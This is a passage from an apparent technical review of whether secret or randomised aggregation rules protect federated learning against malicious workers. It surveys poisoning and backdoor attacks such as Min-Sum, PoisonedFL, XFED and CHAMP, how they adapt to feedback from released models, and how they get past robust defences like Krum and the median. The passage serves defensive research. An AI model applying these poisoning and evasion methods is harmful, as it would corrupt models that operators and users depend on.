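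They then tested whether randomness had made three published defences robust. Each defence added random noise to the input before processing it, so they built a copy of each that always used the same noise. Two of the copies were about as robust as the originals. For the third defence, DiffPure, fixing the noise lowered accuracy under attack from 88 to 67 percent. Alternating between two fixed noise patterns raised it to 83 percent, and cycling through three brought it back to 88 percent.

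Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of the robustness comes from the deterministic part of these defences. DiffPure's loss of 21 points is too large to dismiss. But a cycle of three known patterns is hardly secret, so its success may mean that the attack worked poorly against any variation, even if predictable. An attack designed for all three patterns at once might have done better.

### What carries over to training

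The Nag Factor applies to attacks that need only one success, such as some backdoors. An attacker who wants to ruin the whole model has to succeed over many rounds. In the invented game, suppose the server draws Krum with probability 4/11 every round and the attacker always sends A, so the loss in each round is either 40 or 10. Over 100 rounds, the average loss per round will fall between about 18 and 24 in 19 runs out of 20. Repetition makes a bad average less likely during training, whereas at test time it gives the attacker more chances to succeed once.

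Attacks on average behaviour are more dangerous in training, where the steps add up. An attack that pushes the model one unit in the same direction every round moves it 100 units in 100 rounds, while random pushes of the same size, equally likely to go either way, typically move it about 10 units. The essential test of a random aggregation rule is therefore how it performs against the attacker's best response to the whole mixture. The failure of the classifier experiments shows how easily such a test can be too weak.

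Lucas and colleagues recommend testing every random defence against a deterministic copy. Two such copies are useful for aggregation. In the first, the server announces its draws in advance, so a comparison with the original would show how much secrecy helps. In the second, the server runs every rule in each round and averages the results, weighting each by the probability of drawing that rule. This is possible because aggregation rules output numbers, whereas a classifier that must output a single label cannot average its answers this way.

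On average, this second copy moves the model as far in the right direction as the random draw does. It also does no more damage by the measure in *Fixing by Mixing*, because the squared error of an average is never larger than the average of the squared errors. In the earlier example with Krum and the trimmed mean, an update of −0.1 does damage of 0.32 on average if the server tosses a coin, and 0.25 if it averages the two outputs. So any cap that a secret draw puts on this kind of damage in a single round also holds for averaging, which needs no secret.

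The server can also use a robust rule to combine the outputs, as Hybrid-NR does. When the pool contained Krum, the trimmed mean, the median and the geometric median, the most harmful update reduced the average output to 0.08. The median of the four outputs would have been 0.42, though the median rule alone would have given 0.5.

The random draw takes less computation than averaging, since the server runs only one rule per round. Averaging all 64 rules in MixTailor's pool would take more than four hours over 50,000 rounds, while the draw would take about four minutes. Averaging one rule from each of the four classes would take about 17 minutes. A server with time for averaging has little reason to rely on a secret draw, unless experiments show that the draw preserves accuracy better than expected from the squared error.

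Against either method, an attacker can plan ahead, because the table of losses changes as the model changes. The one-round game leaves this out. The attacker might accept little damage now to steer the model to a point where every rule performs badly. If the damage adds up over the rounds, and the value of the game never exceeds some limit V at any point the model can reach, then the total damage over T rounds is at most T × V on average, however the attacker plans. This limit isn't guaranteed if the server calculates its probabilities only once, from a table made at the start. The server would have to repeat the simulation as training proceeds, especially towards the end, when the ε attack works best.

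## How much does an attacker lose by not knowing the rule?

Hiding the rule or the draw helps the server only if an attack that ruins one rule does less harm to the others. Zhao and colleagues do not explain how the attacker in their tests chose its attack on the secret pool, so their results leave this open. Better evidence comes from experiments in which the same researchers attack the same rules both with and without knowing which rule is in use. The question goes back to two papers, from 2019 and 2021, that ran such experiments.

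### Guessing the wrong rule

Fang and colleagues assumed that an attacker that does not know the rule will guess one and design its updates for the guessed rule. They tested this on the digit classifier described earlier, with an attacker that could see only its own workers' data. The table gives the classifier's error rate.

| Attack | Krum | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 12% | 13% |
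| Built for Krum | 70% | 15% | 18% |
| Built for the trimmed mean | 14% | 25% | 20% |

Fang and colleagues use the same attack for the trimmed mean and the median, so the last row shows a correct guess for both. An attacker who knows the rule adds 56 percentage points to Krum's error rate, 13 to the trimmed mean's and 7 to the median's. An attacker who wrongly guesses the trimmed mean does no harm to Krum. The Krum attack adds less than a quarter as many points to the trimmed mean's error rate as the right attack does. Fang and colleagues describe it as transferring well, but they are comparing relative increases.

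How much an attacker loses by not knowing the rule depends on how well it guesses. Suppose the server picks one of the three rules with equal probability and keeps it throughout training. An attacker who knew the choice would add 25 points to the error rate on average, and one who always sent the Krum attack would add 21. The difference is only four points because nearly all the damage comes from the runs in which the server picks Krum. The server would do much better to use the median and announce it, since either attack would then add at most 7 points. If the total loss were just the average of the losses in each round, the best random mixture of the three rules would use the median 97 percent of the time and reduce the added error by another quarter of a point.

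These figures come from one dataset and a simple classifier. With a neural network on the same digits, the attack on the median added 22 points instead of 6, and nobody measured transfer for the network.

An attacker can do more damage by guessing the wrong rule. Fang and colleagues also tried a server that first rejects the updates that most increase the loss on 100 validation examples. With this step in front of the trimmed mean, the attack built for the trimmed mean left the error rate at 12 percent, while the attack built for Krum raised it to 18 percent.

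### Doing without a guess

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021), in *Manipulating the Byzantine*, showed that the attacker does not have to guess. Their attacks push the average honest update in a harmful direction as far as some limit allows. A tailored attack finds the limit by running the server's rule. Two rule-agnostic attacks take it from the honest updates themselves:

- Min-Max keeps the malicious update no farther from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other.
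- Min-Sum adds up the squared distances from the malicious update to all the honest ones, and keeps the total no larger than the largest such total for an honest update.

In the worked example with honest updates of −1, 0.5, 1.5 and 3, both limits let the attacker send an update as low as −1, which equals the lowest honest update. This does the most harm possible to Krum, the trimmed mean and the median, as did the update of −1.5 considered earlier. The attacker would therefore gain nothing from knowing the rule, though it does need to see the honest updates.

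In real training, the attacker did lose something by not knowing the rule. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr trained a neural network on CIFAR-10 with 50 workers, a fifth of them malicious. The table shows how many points of accuracy the network lost when the attacker could see all the honest updates.

| Rule | Accuracy, no attack | Tailored | Min-Max | Min-Sum | A Little Is Enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
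| Krum | 53.5% | 43.6 | 17.4 | 30.1 | 9.9 |
| Multi-Krum | 67.6% | 36.8 | 27.8 | 30.8 | 20.5 |
| Bulyan | 66.9% | 45.6 | 35.5 | 44.5 | 33.8 |
| Trimmed mean | 67.7% | 45.8 | 41.6 | 33.5 | 22.8 |
| Median | 65.5% | 40.9 | 34.7 | 39.6 | 20.7 |

Averaged over the five rules, the tailored attacks did 42.5 points of damage and Min-Sum did 35.7. An attacker who always used Min-Sum would therefore do 84 percent as much damage without knowing the rule. Min-Sum still did 33.8 points of damage when the attacker also could not see the honest workers' updates.

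Not knowing the rule hurt the attacker most against Krum, by 13.5 points, and hardly at all against Bulyan and the median. Krum uses a single update, so an attacker who knows the rule can tune that update to be as harmful as possible while still being selected. The other rules combine several updates, including honest ones, so the attacker gains less from tuning.

The gap also varied with the data. On FEMNIST, where each worker holds one person's handwriting, Krum lost 30 points under the tailored attack but only 10 under Min-Sum. The trimmed mean, however, lost 29.7 points under Min-Max and 24.3 under the tailored attack. An attacker who knows the rule can still use Min-Max, so the tailored attack was not the best one available. The analysis by Zhao and colleagues assumes that each tailored attack is the most damaging one against its own rule, which is not always true of the published attacks.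 Small differences may also be due to chance, since each figure is an average of three runs. In one case, an attacker who knew less did 3.9 points more damage.

The strength of the attack and the strength of the defence each mattered more than whether the attacker knew the rule. The same five rules lost only 15 points on average to Fang and colleagues' older tailored attack, less than half as much as they lost to Min-Sum. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's divide-and-conquer defence lost at most 6.1 points on this task, even to an attack designed for it.

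Secrecy helped most with a defence tested by Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, in which the server leaves out each update in turn and rejects those whose presence does the most harm on validation data. An attacker who knows this rule can send many enormous updates. Leaving out any one of them has almost no effect while the others remain, so the server cannot identify which to reject. On Purchase, a set of customer records, this attack reduced accuracy by 89 points, compared with 19 for Min-Max. A server could hardly rely on secrecy for that 70-point difference, however, because sending enormous updates is also the obvious way to ruin plain averaging, and an attacker who doesn't know the rule might well try it first.

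A rule-agnostic attacker doesn't know which rule the server uses, but it can still know the published ones. To choose the harmful direction, it simulates training on its own computers, tries several directions against published rules, and takes the one that works against most of them. An unpublished rule might make this choice less reliable, but the limit on distance would stay the same because it comes from the honest updates.

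### Attacks built for an unknown defence

A Little Is Enough (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) is the oldest well-known attack of this kind. As described earlier, the attacker submits the average honest update, shifted slightly. In *OBLIVION*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) explain that this malicious update lies between the average and the honest updates that happen to point the attacker's way, so the honest updates on the other side look like outliers. In the CIFAR-10 tests above, with a fifth of the workers malicious, the attack lowered accuracy by 10 to 34 points. On Purchase, however, it raised Krum's accuracy by almost 16 points. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr attribute this to the noise acting as regularisation, which keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely.

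Oblivion modifies such attacks in two ways. It concentrates the damage on the parameters that matter most to the model's predictions, since most of a large model's parameters matter little, and it smooths the malicious updates over successive rounds. Zhang and colleagues added it to A Little Is Enough, Min-Max and Min-Sum, with a fifth of the workers compromised, and tested it on three datasets against Multi-Krum, the trimmed mean, the median and AFA, a rule that discards updates pointing in unusual directions. Averaged over the four rules, Oblivion lowered accuracy by a further 3.5 to 19.5 points, depending on the attack and dataset. The largest single drop was 39 points, for A Little Is Enough against Multi-Krum on FEMNIST. They don't report accuracy without an attack, so the total damage is unknown.

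Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, found that in earlier attacks, malicious updates from different rounds partly cancel out. They trained a digit classifier with the trimmed mean and measured the share of parameters that each malicious update pushed in the opposite direction from the previous round. Under the attack of Fang and colleagues, this share was about 10 percent for nearly the first 1,000 rounds, and the model's error was high. The share later rose above 40 percent, and the model recovered.

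Their own attack, PoisonedFL, picks a random direction at the start and pushes the model that way in every round. It changes only the strength of the push, based on how the released model has been moving. The attacker doesn't need to know the rule or any honest worker's data. It runs one fake worker for every five genuine ones, so a sixth of all workers are fake. In tests on five datasets against eight defences, PoisonedFL raised the error rate by at least 16 points every time, and often to the level of random guessing. The table compares its error rates on CIFAR-10 with those of two attacks from Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, both of which could see every honest update.

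| Rule | No attack | Tailored | Min-Max | PoisonedFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 35% | 45% | 45% | 90% |
| Median | 34% | 51% | 55% | 90% |
| Trimmed mean | 35% | 53% | 49% | 90% |

The tailored attack, which relies on knowing the rule, and Min-Max, which does not, differed by at most four points either way. PoisonedFL did more than twice as much damage as either with far less information. Knowing the rule could still help, because an informed attacker could also keep its updates in one direction and would have a better idea of how large to make them. According to the supplement to *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, enormous updates worked about as well as updates of adjusted size against the median and the trimmed mean, but adjusted updates did much better against Multi-Krum, because it discards oversized updates entirely. An attacker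 who knew the rule would know from the first round whether to limit the size of its updates.

Mouri and colleagues removed communication between the malicious workers as well. In their attack, XFED, each compromised worker computes its honest update and pushes it in the opposite direction. It estimates how far it can safely push from how far the shared model moved in earlier rounds. They tested XFED on six datasets against nine defences, with a fifth of the workers malicious, and report that it got past eight. The exception was FLTrust, which relies on trusted data and lost less than 9 points in every test. On MNIST, the losses ranged from 7 points under FLTrust to 81 under SignGuard, a rule that filters out suspicious updates.

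The damage XFED did to the rules it got past varied widely, and Multi-Krum lost only 10 to 22 points of accuracy. On CIFAR-10, XFED came close to an informed attacker. It lowered accuracy by 26 points with the median, 51 with the trimmed mean and 22 with Multi-Krum, compared with 35, 52 and 13 for the attack of Fang and colleagues, in which the workers cooperated and knew the rule. However, that attack is fairly weak for an informed one. Mouri and colleagues did not include the stronger tailored attacks of Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, so their results probably understate what an attacker gains from knowing the rule.

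Mouri and colleagues also reran PoisonedFL. Under the attack, Multi-Krum lost 3.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.7 on MNIST, where Xie, Fang and Gong had found losses of 55 and 73. A likely reason is that the new CIFAR-10 runs lasted 255 rounds and the original ones 10,000, and a steady push in one direction adds up over time. The models and the numbers of workers also differed. Even in the short runs, the median lost 38 points and the trimmed mean 51, so PoisonedFL was weak mainly against a rule that can throw out a whole update.

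### Why the attacks transfer

Robust rules use different calculations, but nearly all are based on the assumption that a harmful update looks unusual. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr list three signs that the rules are designed to detect: a large distance from the other updates, an abnormal length, and a different distribution of values. An attacker who stays within the spread of the honest updates avoids all three, and so does not need to know which one the server checks.

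In the worked example, the malicious −1 is an exact copy of an honest update. As with the lower limit on κ described earlier, no rule that only compares the updates in one round can prevent all of the damage, even if the rule is secret.

An attack can succeed even when the rule rejects most of the malicious updates. In the PoisonedFL tests on the Purchase dataset, Multi-Krum accepted about a third of them, according to the supplement. The error rate still rose from 11 to 74 percent, because the accepted updates all pushed the model in the same direction.

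Both Fang and colleagues and Shejwalkar and Houmansadr found that attacks generally grew stronger as the workers' data became less alike. Widely spread honest updates can hide a larger malicious update. Krum on FEMNIST was an exception. The honest updates there were so scattered that the Min-Max attack allowed a malicious update far from all of them, which Krum easily discarded, and accuracy fell by a tenth of a point.

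An attack should transfer less easily to a rule that judges updates by a different standard. FLTrust compares updates against the server's own data instead of against the other workers, which may be why it withstood XFED. But in the longer tests, PoisonedFL raised FLTrust's error rate on CIFAR-10 from 35 to 89 percent. On Purchase, FLTrust gave the malicious updates about as much weight on average as the honest ones.

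An attacker who knows the rule can still tune the attack to it. Oblivion has a setting for the share of parameters to concentrate on, and Zhang and colleagues tried three values when adding it to the Min-Max attack on the Purchase dataset. A share of 10 percent was best against the trimmed mean and the median, while 30 percent was best against Multi-Krum and AFA. An attacker who used 10 percent against every rule would do 8 points less damage against Multi-Krum, 4 less against AFA and no less against the other two, so keeping the rule secret would have reduced the damage by 3 points on average.

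### Why Zhao and colleagues found so little damage

These results seem to contradict Zhao and colleagues, whose three rule-agnostic attacks did little damage against any defence. Much of the difference comes from their choice of attacks. Two of them, random noise and training on wrong labels, also did almost no harm in the main digit test of Fang and colleagues, even with a fifth of the workers compromised. The third, A Little Is Enough, did only 60 percent as much damage as Min-Sum on CIFAR-10. Zhao and colleagues borrowed the tailored attacks of Shejwalkar and Houmansadr for the same experiments but left out Min-Max and Min-Sum, so the rule-agnostic attacks they tested were weaker than those an attacker who did not know the rule could have used.

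Their attacker also controlled at most a tenth of the workers instead of a fifth, and because the server sampled the workers, some rounds included few or no malicious ones. Sampling alone roughly halved the average loss over the five rules in the table when Shejwalkar and Houmansadr had the server use 10 of its 50 workers per round. The loss fell from 21.5 to 11.6 points for A Little Is Enough and from 35.7 to 17.7 for Min-Sum.

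A server can still be vulnerable when few workers are malicious. Mouri and colleagues report that XFED broke five of their nine defences on MNIST when only 5 percent of workers were malicious. None of those five was in Zhao and colleagues' pool, so the result does not show how XFED would have affected their server.

The same attack can have very different effects even on the same dataset. On FEMNIST, which Zhao and colleagues also used, A Little Is Enough lowered Multi-Krum's accuracy by 16 points in the tests of Shejwalkar and Houmansadr but by less than 1 point in those of Xie, Fang and Gong, with a similar share of malicious workers. The two teams set the strength of the attack differently, which may account for part of the gap. Because its effect varies so much between studies, the attack is a poor measure of what an uninformed attacker can do.

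### Against a randomised pool

The papers that introduced Min-Max, Min-Sum, Oblivion, PoisonedFL and XFED tested them only against fixed defences, not against a server that draws its rule from a pool. Experiments by Zhao and colleagues and experiments on MixTailor did test A Little Is Enough against such a server, but the attack did too little harm to any of the rules compared there to distinguish between them.

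The results for fixed rules allow a rough estimate. Suppose a server drew uniformly from the five rules in the CIFAR-10 table, and its accuracy under attack was the average of theirs. Its accuracy under Min-Sum would be 28.5 percent. A server that announced it would always use Multi-Krum, and faced the attack tailored to that rule, would have 30.8 percent accuracy. The secret draw would do slightly worse, even though its attacker knew less, because some of the five rules do badly under Min-Sum.

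In practice, the pool's accuracy may not be a simple average of its rules' accuracies. A few rounds with a rule that resists the attack might repair much of the damage, and the pool would then do better than the average. But Zhao and colleagues say random draws help because they interrupt a tailored attack, and there is less for them to interrupt in a rule-agnostic one. PoisonedFL pushes in the same direction whichever rule the server draws, and it would keep making progress as long as most of the rules let part of the push through. A fair test would run Min-Sum and PoisonedFL for several thousand rounds against both the pool and its best single rule.

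## Can an attacker learn enough by probing?

An attack can respond to what the server does without knowing the rule. PoisonedFL and the XFED attack of Mouri and colleagues both adjust the strength of their updates according to how the shared model has been changing. An attacker can also use each round to test the rule. A malicious worker knows what it sent and can calculate the aggregate from the models before and after the round, so it lacks only the honest updates and the rule.

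*Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems* (2020) describes how the worker can also estimate the honest updates. Late in training, these updates change little between rounds, so the worker can subtract its own contribution from the last result and use the remainder to predict the others' next updates. This works for averaging, where the result is a sum, but not for Krum.

The attacker may want to know which rule the server uses, or only whether its last update got through, which takes much less information to learn.

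### Identifying a fixed rule

To identify the rule, the attacker needs a list of candidates. After each round it runs every candidate on its own update and on stand-ins for the honest ones, and compares the results with the real aggregate. For any two candidates A and B, Bayes's rule gives:

odds of A against B after the round = odds before the round × (probability of the released model under A / its probability under B)

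Suppose the server uses one of two rules, which the attacker considers equally likely. Each released model is three times as probable under the true rule as under the other. The odds in favour of the true rule start at 1 to 1 and triple every round, reaching 3⁵ to 1, or 243 to 1, after five rounds.

A longer list of candidates delays the attacker only slightly, but weaker evidence delays it much longer. The table shows how many rounds the attacker needs to be 99 percent sure which candidate is correct, assuming the evidence counts equally against every wrong one.

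| Evidence per round | 2 candidates | 8 candidates | 64 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 1 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| 1.1 to 1 | 49 | 69 | 92 |
| 1.01 to 1 | 462 | 658 | 879 |

The ratios are invented, and no published experiment appears to have measured real ratios or tried to identify a hidden aggregation rule from released models. Zhao and colleagues concede that repeated trials would reveal the best attack on a fixed secret rule, but did not run such trials. We therefore don't know whether a secret rule would last for five rounds or for all of training.

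There is reason to expect strong evidence from probing, because a large model has millions of parameters and each one allows a separate comparison. Krum is especially easy to recognise, because whenever it selects the attacker's update, the aggregate matches that update in every parameter. This would practically never happen under a median or a trimmed mean.

The attacker can also choose updates that distinguish the candidate rules. In the worked example with honest updates of −1, 0.5, 1.5 and 3, changing the fifth update from 0.6 to 1.4 moves the average by 0.16, the trimmed mean by 0.27, and both the median and Krum by 0.8. Sending −0.1 then distinguishes the median, which returns 0.5, from Krum, which returns −0.1. But in real training the honest updates change every round, so the attacker cannot vary its own update while the others stay fixed. If its stand-ins are poor, the predictions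 for different rules overlap and the ratio falls towards 1.

### Probing a server that draws its rule

If the server draws a new rule every round, an attacker can't predict the next draw from past ones, but it can use them to estimate the probabilities. Suppose the server draws Krum with probability 4/11 and the attacker can identify each draw afterwards. 95% of the time, the attacker's estimate of that probability will be within about 10 percentage points after 100 rounds and within 3 points after 1,000.

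An attacker can also compare attacks directly, without first learning about the rules. In the invented game between Krum and the median, attack A does more damage on average than attack B if the server chooses between the two rules with a fair coin. An attacker who does not know this could try each attack for 20 rounds and keep the more damaging one. The damage varies with the rule drawn, but an attacker who can measure it in each round will choose A about 19 times in 20.

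The same experiment is useless against a server that picks Krum with the optimal probability of 4/11, because both attacks then do equal damage on average. Well-chosen probabilities already allow for the most damage this kind of probing can lead to, provided that the server's table of losses includes the attacks that matter. Hiding the pool helps a server more when its probabilities are poor, but such a server also loses the most if an attacker experiments.

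Zhao and colleagues recommend weighted draws, whose probabilities depend on the updates in the current round, so an attacker might also learn which updates make the server more likely to choose a vulnerable rule. An attacker can't steer a uniform draw this way, because its probabilities don't depend on the updates.

### Learning whether an update got through

*Stealth by Conformity* (McGaughey, Martínez del Rincón and Alouani, 2025) presents a backdoor attack called CHAMP that never tries to identify the aggregation rule. The attacker sees only its own data and the released models. It wants the model to mislabel images of one class whenever they carry a small white square in the corner.

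In each round, the attacker trains six small reference models on its own data. Three of them contain the backdoor in varying strengths and three are clean. It then trains a simple classifier to tell the outputs of backdoored models from those of clean ones, and applies this classifier to the shared model's outputs on marked images. The result, v, is the share of these images on which the shared model appears to contain the backdoor. The attacker uses v to set the balance in its next update:

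α = 1 − (average of v over the last k rounds)

loss = (error on the backdoor task) + α × (distance from the last shared model)

When v is low, the attacker infers that the server has been rejecting its updates, so it raises α to keep the next update closer to the shared model. It lowers α when v is high and concentrates on the backdoor. In the CIFAR-10 tests k was 5, so an average v of 0.2 over five rounds would give an α of 0.8.

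The tests used ten workers, one of them malicious, with similar data and all taking part in every round. After 100 rounds on CIFAR-10, adding the distance term to an ordinary backdoor attack raised its success rate from 3.1 to 100 percent against Krum, from 1.4 to 83.0 percent against Multi-Krum, and from 18.4 to 29.4 percent against the median. Accuracy on unmarked images fell by less than a percentage point in each case, so an operator would have had little reason to suspect an attack.

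Under plain averaging, with no defence, the ordinary backdoor succeeded 51 percent of the time. Once CHAMP had got past Krum, the model was therefore worse off than if the server had used plain averaging, because no honest updates dilute the attacker's model when Krum selects it.

### How much CHAMP depends on the rule

McGaughey and colleagues describe the attack as independent of the aggregation rule, but they tried three ways of measuring distance and say that their main results use the best one for each rule. An attacker needs to know the rule to choose the best measure in advance. Their separate results for the three measures show how much weaker the attack would be if an attacker who did not know the rule chose a worse one. The Huber measure in the table squares small differences but counts large ones less heavily.

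| Rule | Ordinary backdoor | Euclidean distance | Cosine similarity | Huber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 3.1% | 100% | 2.5% | 100% |
| Multi-Krum | 1.4% | 88.9% | 1.5% | 83.0% |
| Bulyan | 0.8% | 79.1% | 3.6% | 82.1% |
| Median | 18.4% | 26.6% | 29.4% | 27.4% |
| Trimmed mean | 23.1% | 22.1% | 37.4% | 27.0% |
| Geometric median | 43.4% | 42.6% | 45.7% | 45.5% |

Cosine similarity was the best measure against both medians and the trimmed mean, but it failed completely against Krum, Multi-Krum and Bulyan. The ordinary backdoor succeeded 18 percent of the time on average across the study's nine rules. An attacker who always chose the best measure for each rule would have averaged 62 percent, one who always used Huber 56 percent, and one who always used cosine similarity only 22 percent.

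McGaughey and colleagues recommend Huber for an attacker who does not know the rule. An attacker who followed this advice would keep about six-sevenths of the gain, although the recommendation comes from the same tests that produced these figures. An attacker who started with cosine similarity might notice from a persistently low v that the attack was not working, and switch. McGaughey and colleagues did not test this.

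Their experiments also leave open how much of the gain comes from the feedback. The ordinary backdoor has neither the distance term nor the feedback, so the rise from 3.1 to 100 percent combines the effects of both. Testing the attack with a fixed α would separate these effects, but the published comparisons don't include that test. The researchers did compare their classifier with a cruder signal, the share of marked images that the shared model already mislabels. The attacker still got past the rules with this signal, but then stayed too cautious because the backdoor's success rate rose slowly. A precise signal therefore seems to help, but a well-chosen fixed α might have done nearly as well.

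The attack also took time. Against Multi-Krum with Euclidean distance, the success rate was 31 percent after 50 rounds and 89 percent after 100.

### Blind covert poisoning

Wei and colleagues' attack on an unknown rule uses a simpler signal. One malicious worker compares the model it sent with the next model the server releases. If the distance is below a threshold, the worker treats its model as accepted and takes a larger harmful step next time. Otherwise it takes a smaller one. The other malicious workers send near copies of the first worker's model.

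This signal works well against Krum, because the distance is almost zero when Krum selects the malicious model or one of its copies. Under the trimmed mean, the released model averages values from many workers, so the attacker must choose a threshold without knowing what distance indicates success.

Wei and colleagues tested the attack on MNIST with 50 workers. The attacker wanted the model to read each digit as the one below it, and 0 as 9. Against Krum, the share of test images that received the attacker's label after 300 rounds depended heavily on the number of malicious workers:

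| Malicious workers | Blind attack | Training on wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 76% | 2% |
| 16% | 40% | 2% |
| 12% | 12% | 5% |
| 8% | 13% | 2% |
| 4% | 9% | 2% |

An informed version of the attack gives some idea of how much the missing knowledge hindered the blind attacker. The informed attacker also saw only its own workers' data but knew that the server used Krum. With 20 percent of the workers malicious, it reached 55 percent after 50 rounds and 70 percent after 70. The blind attacker reached a similar level, 76 percent, after 300 rounds. Wei and colleagues do not report the blind attack after 70 rounds or the informed one after 300, so it is unclear how many of those 300 rounds the blind attacker needed. The results suggest that a secret rule can slow an attacker down without stopping it.

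Anyone who tests the model will notice this attack if three-quarters of all digits receive the wrong label. CHAMP leaves ordinary accuracy almost unchanged, so it is the more realistic danger for a server that checks its models.

In *3DFed* (2023), the attacker gets feedback in a third way, by planting indicators in the backdoored model it sends and looking for them in the next shared model. It then adjusts three kinds of camouflage: a limit on how far training may move the model, added noise, and decoy models. The indicators presumably have to sit in parts of the model that honest training barely changes, or the other workers' updates would hide them.

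### Attackers that learn by simulation

Researchers who built reinforcement-learning attackers decided against training them on the live server, where an attacker would try updates and keep whatever works. *Learning to Attack Federated Learning* (Li, Sun and Zheng, 2022) considers this infeasible because it needs too many trials. *Learning to Backdoor Federated Learning* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2023) judges it unlikely to work because a malicious worker gets few chances to attack and little feedback.

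Both teams let the attacker practise in a simulation of the training process instead. The simulation includes the server's defence, so the attacker has to know the rule beforehand. Li, Sun and Zheng also give it the step size, the number of workers and the share of workers that the server samples in each round. Their attacker uses the released models to learn what kind of data honest workers hold, rather than which rule the server uses. For the first 100 of 1,000 rounds, the malicious workers behave honestly and search for artificial images that would explain the changes in the shared model, because attacking at the same time would make this information less clear.

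In the MNIST tests, 20 of 100 workers were malicious and the server sampled ten workers per round. Under Krum, accuracy quickly fell to about 10 percent once the attack began, which is no better than guessing. A stronger defence, which clipped the updates and then took the median, kept accuracy at about 50 percent on average. In one test, the reconstructed images added little to the attack. Accuracy stayed below 10 percent with them and recovered only to about 20 percent without them. The attacker could evidently simulate honest workers quite well from the 200 images it already had.

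The backdoor attacker of Li, Wu and colleagues reached a success rate of almost 100 percent within 100 rounds against both Krum and the median, but needed 220 rounds against a rule that limits the length of each update. These results apply to attackers who know the rule. Li, Sun and Zheng leave attacks on an unknown rule to future work, and suggest that a server could defend itself by changing its rule or its sampling rate during training.

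An attacker could respond by practising against many rules. *A Meta-Reinforcement Learning-Based Poisoning Attack Framework Against Federated Learning* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that uses meta-learning, in which a program trains on many versions of a task so that it can adapt quickly to another. The paper reports that the attack cut accuracy to about 10 percent on three datasets under various aggregation rules. If one learned strategy works that widely, an attacker has less need to find out which rule it faces.

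### What weakens the feedback

Sampling workers limits how often an attacker can experiment. If the server picks a tenth of the workers each round, a single malicious worker takes part about once in ten rounds, so it needs about 50 rounds to get five informative ones. Colluding workers avoid most of this delay. If 20 of 100 workers are malicious and the server picks ten per round, at least one malicious worker takes part in about 90 percent of rounds.

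Sampling also makes each observation less precise if only the sampled workers receive the model. A worker that returns after ten rounds sees the combined effect of all ten. Li, Sun and Zheng divide the total change by the number of rounds, which gives the attacker an average step. When the server also draws a new rule each round, that average mixes the outputs of several rules and reveals little about any one draw. It may still reveal how the pool of rules behaves on average, which is what the attacker needs to choose its best attack.

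Differences between the workers' data make the honest updates harder to guess, but they also give the attacker more room. Wei and colleagues tested the attack of Fang and colleagues against Krum with an attacker who saw only its own workers. Krum selected the malicious update in 83 percent of rounds when the workers had similar data and in 59 percent when the data differed most. The success of the blind attack against the trimmed mean rose from 35 to 70 percent over the same range. CHAMP's tests used only similar data, so they do not show which effect would be stronger there.

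Rules that treat each parameter separately give an attacker a weaker signal than rules that accept or reject whole updates. McGaughey and colleagues explain that under the median and the trimmed mean, CHAMP's classifier could not make strong predictions about whether the backdoor had worked. Against the median on Fashion-MNIST, CHAMP did slightly worse than the ordinary backdoor, at 20 percent compared with 24 percent. This protection comes from the rule itself, so it remains even if the server announces the rule. But the median was also one of the easier rules for the ordinary backdoor to get past, so a server that used it would give up some protection against simple attackers to gain protection against adaptive ones.

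A secret draw should disturb the feedback as well. If the server alternates at random between Krum and the median, a rejected update may have been too extreme for both rules or only for the one drawn that round. CHAMP averages its signal over several rounds, which would smooth out some of this noise. But no published experiment appears to have tested CHAMP, the blind attack or any other feedback attack against a randomised pool. Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the pool from the start, so they had no need to test what it could learn by probing.

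A server can also penalise failed probes. In the defence of Wang and colleagues, the server keeps a count for each worker, adding one when it excludes the worker and subtracting one when it accepts the worker. It divides the worker's influence by a penalty factor raised to the power of that count. With a factor of 2, five rejected probes would cut a worker's influence to 1/32, and the worker would need five accepted rounds to recover. An attacker with several workers could probe with some and attack with the others, which would keep their influence.

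The server gets better feedback than any attacker, because it sees every update. *Meta Stackelberg Game* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses this advantage in a defence that trains against simulated attackers and then adapts to the real one. Removing either the simulation or the adaptation made the defence fail. The server adapts for the first 50 rounds on MNIST and the first 100 on CIFAR-10. Whatever an attacker learns about its behaviour during those rounds may soon be out of date, but the strategy is fixed afterwards, and the attacker can study it for the rest of training.

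As part of this defence, the server cleans the model of possible backdoors after the final round. The cleaning does not affect the models sent out during training, so an attacker cannot use them to tell how much of its backdoor will survive. But Li, Li and colleagues also have the server send a cleaned copy to any worker that leaves early, so an attacker with several workers could withdraw one to see what the cleaning does.

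## What can be kept secret besides the rule?

A server can publish its whole method, including the aggregation rule, and withhold only the random numbers or the data it uses. These secrets are closer to Kerckhoffs's replaceable key than a hidden rule is, because the server can draw new random numbers every round and, with more effort, collect new data. But a secret of this kind protects the model only if an attacker who knows everything else would do more damage by learning it.

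### Which workers take part

In a large federation, the server picks a random subset of workers each round. The choice stays secret only until the server sends out the model, because each selected worker then knows it is taking part. A malicious worker can attack whenever the server picks it.

Keeping the list of selected workers secret matters mainly if the attacker can choose which workers to take over. Suppose the server picks 10 of 50 workers at random each round, and the attacker can control any ten. If the attacker saw the list in advance, it could take over all ten workers in that round. The list would be of little use to an attacker who had to keep the same ten workers throughout, an average of two of whom would be picked each round.

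In Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's CIFAR-10 tests, sampling 10 of 50 workers weakened tailored attacks almost as much as it weakened the rule-agnostic attacks discussed earlier. The average loss from tailored attacks across the five rules fell from 42.5 to 23.9 points. The loss fell most for the trimmed mean, from 45.8 to 14.0 points, while Krum's fell only from 43.6 to 34.0. The benefit comes from rounds with few or no malicious workers. Such rounds would be just as common if the server published its selections in advance, so the benefit does not depend on secrecy.

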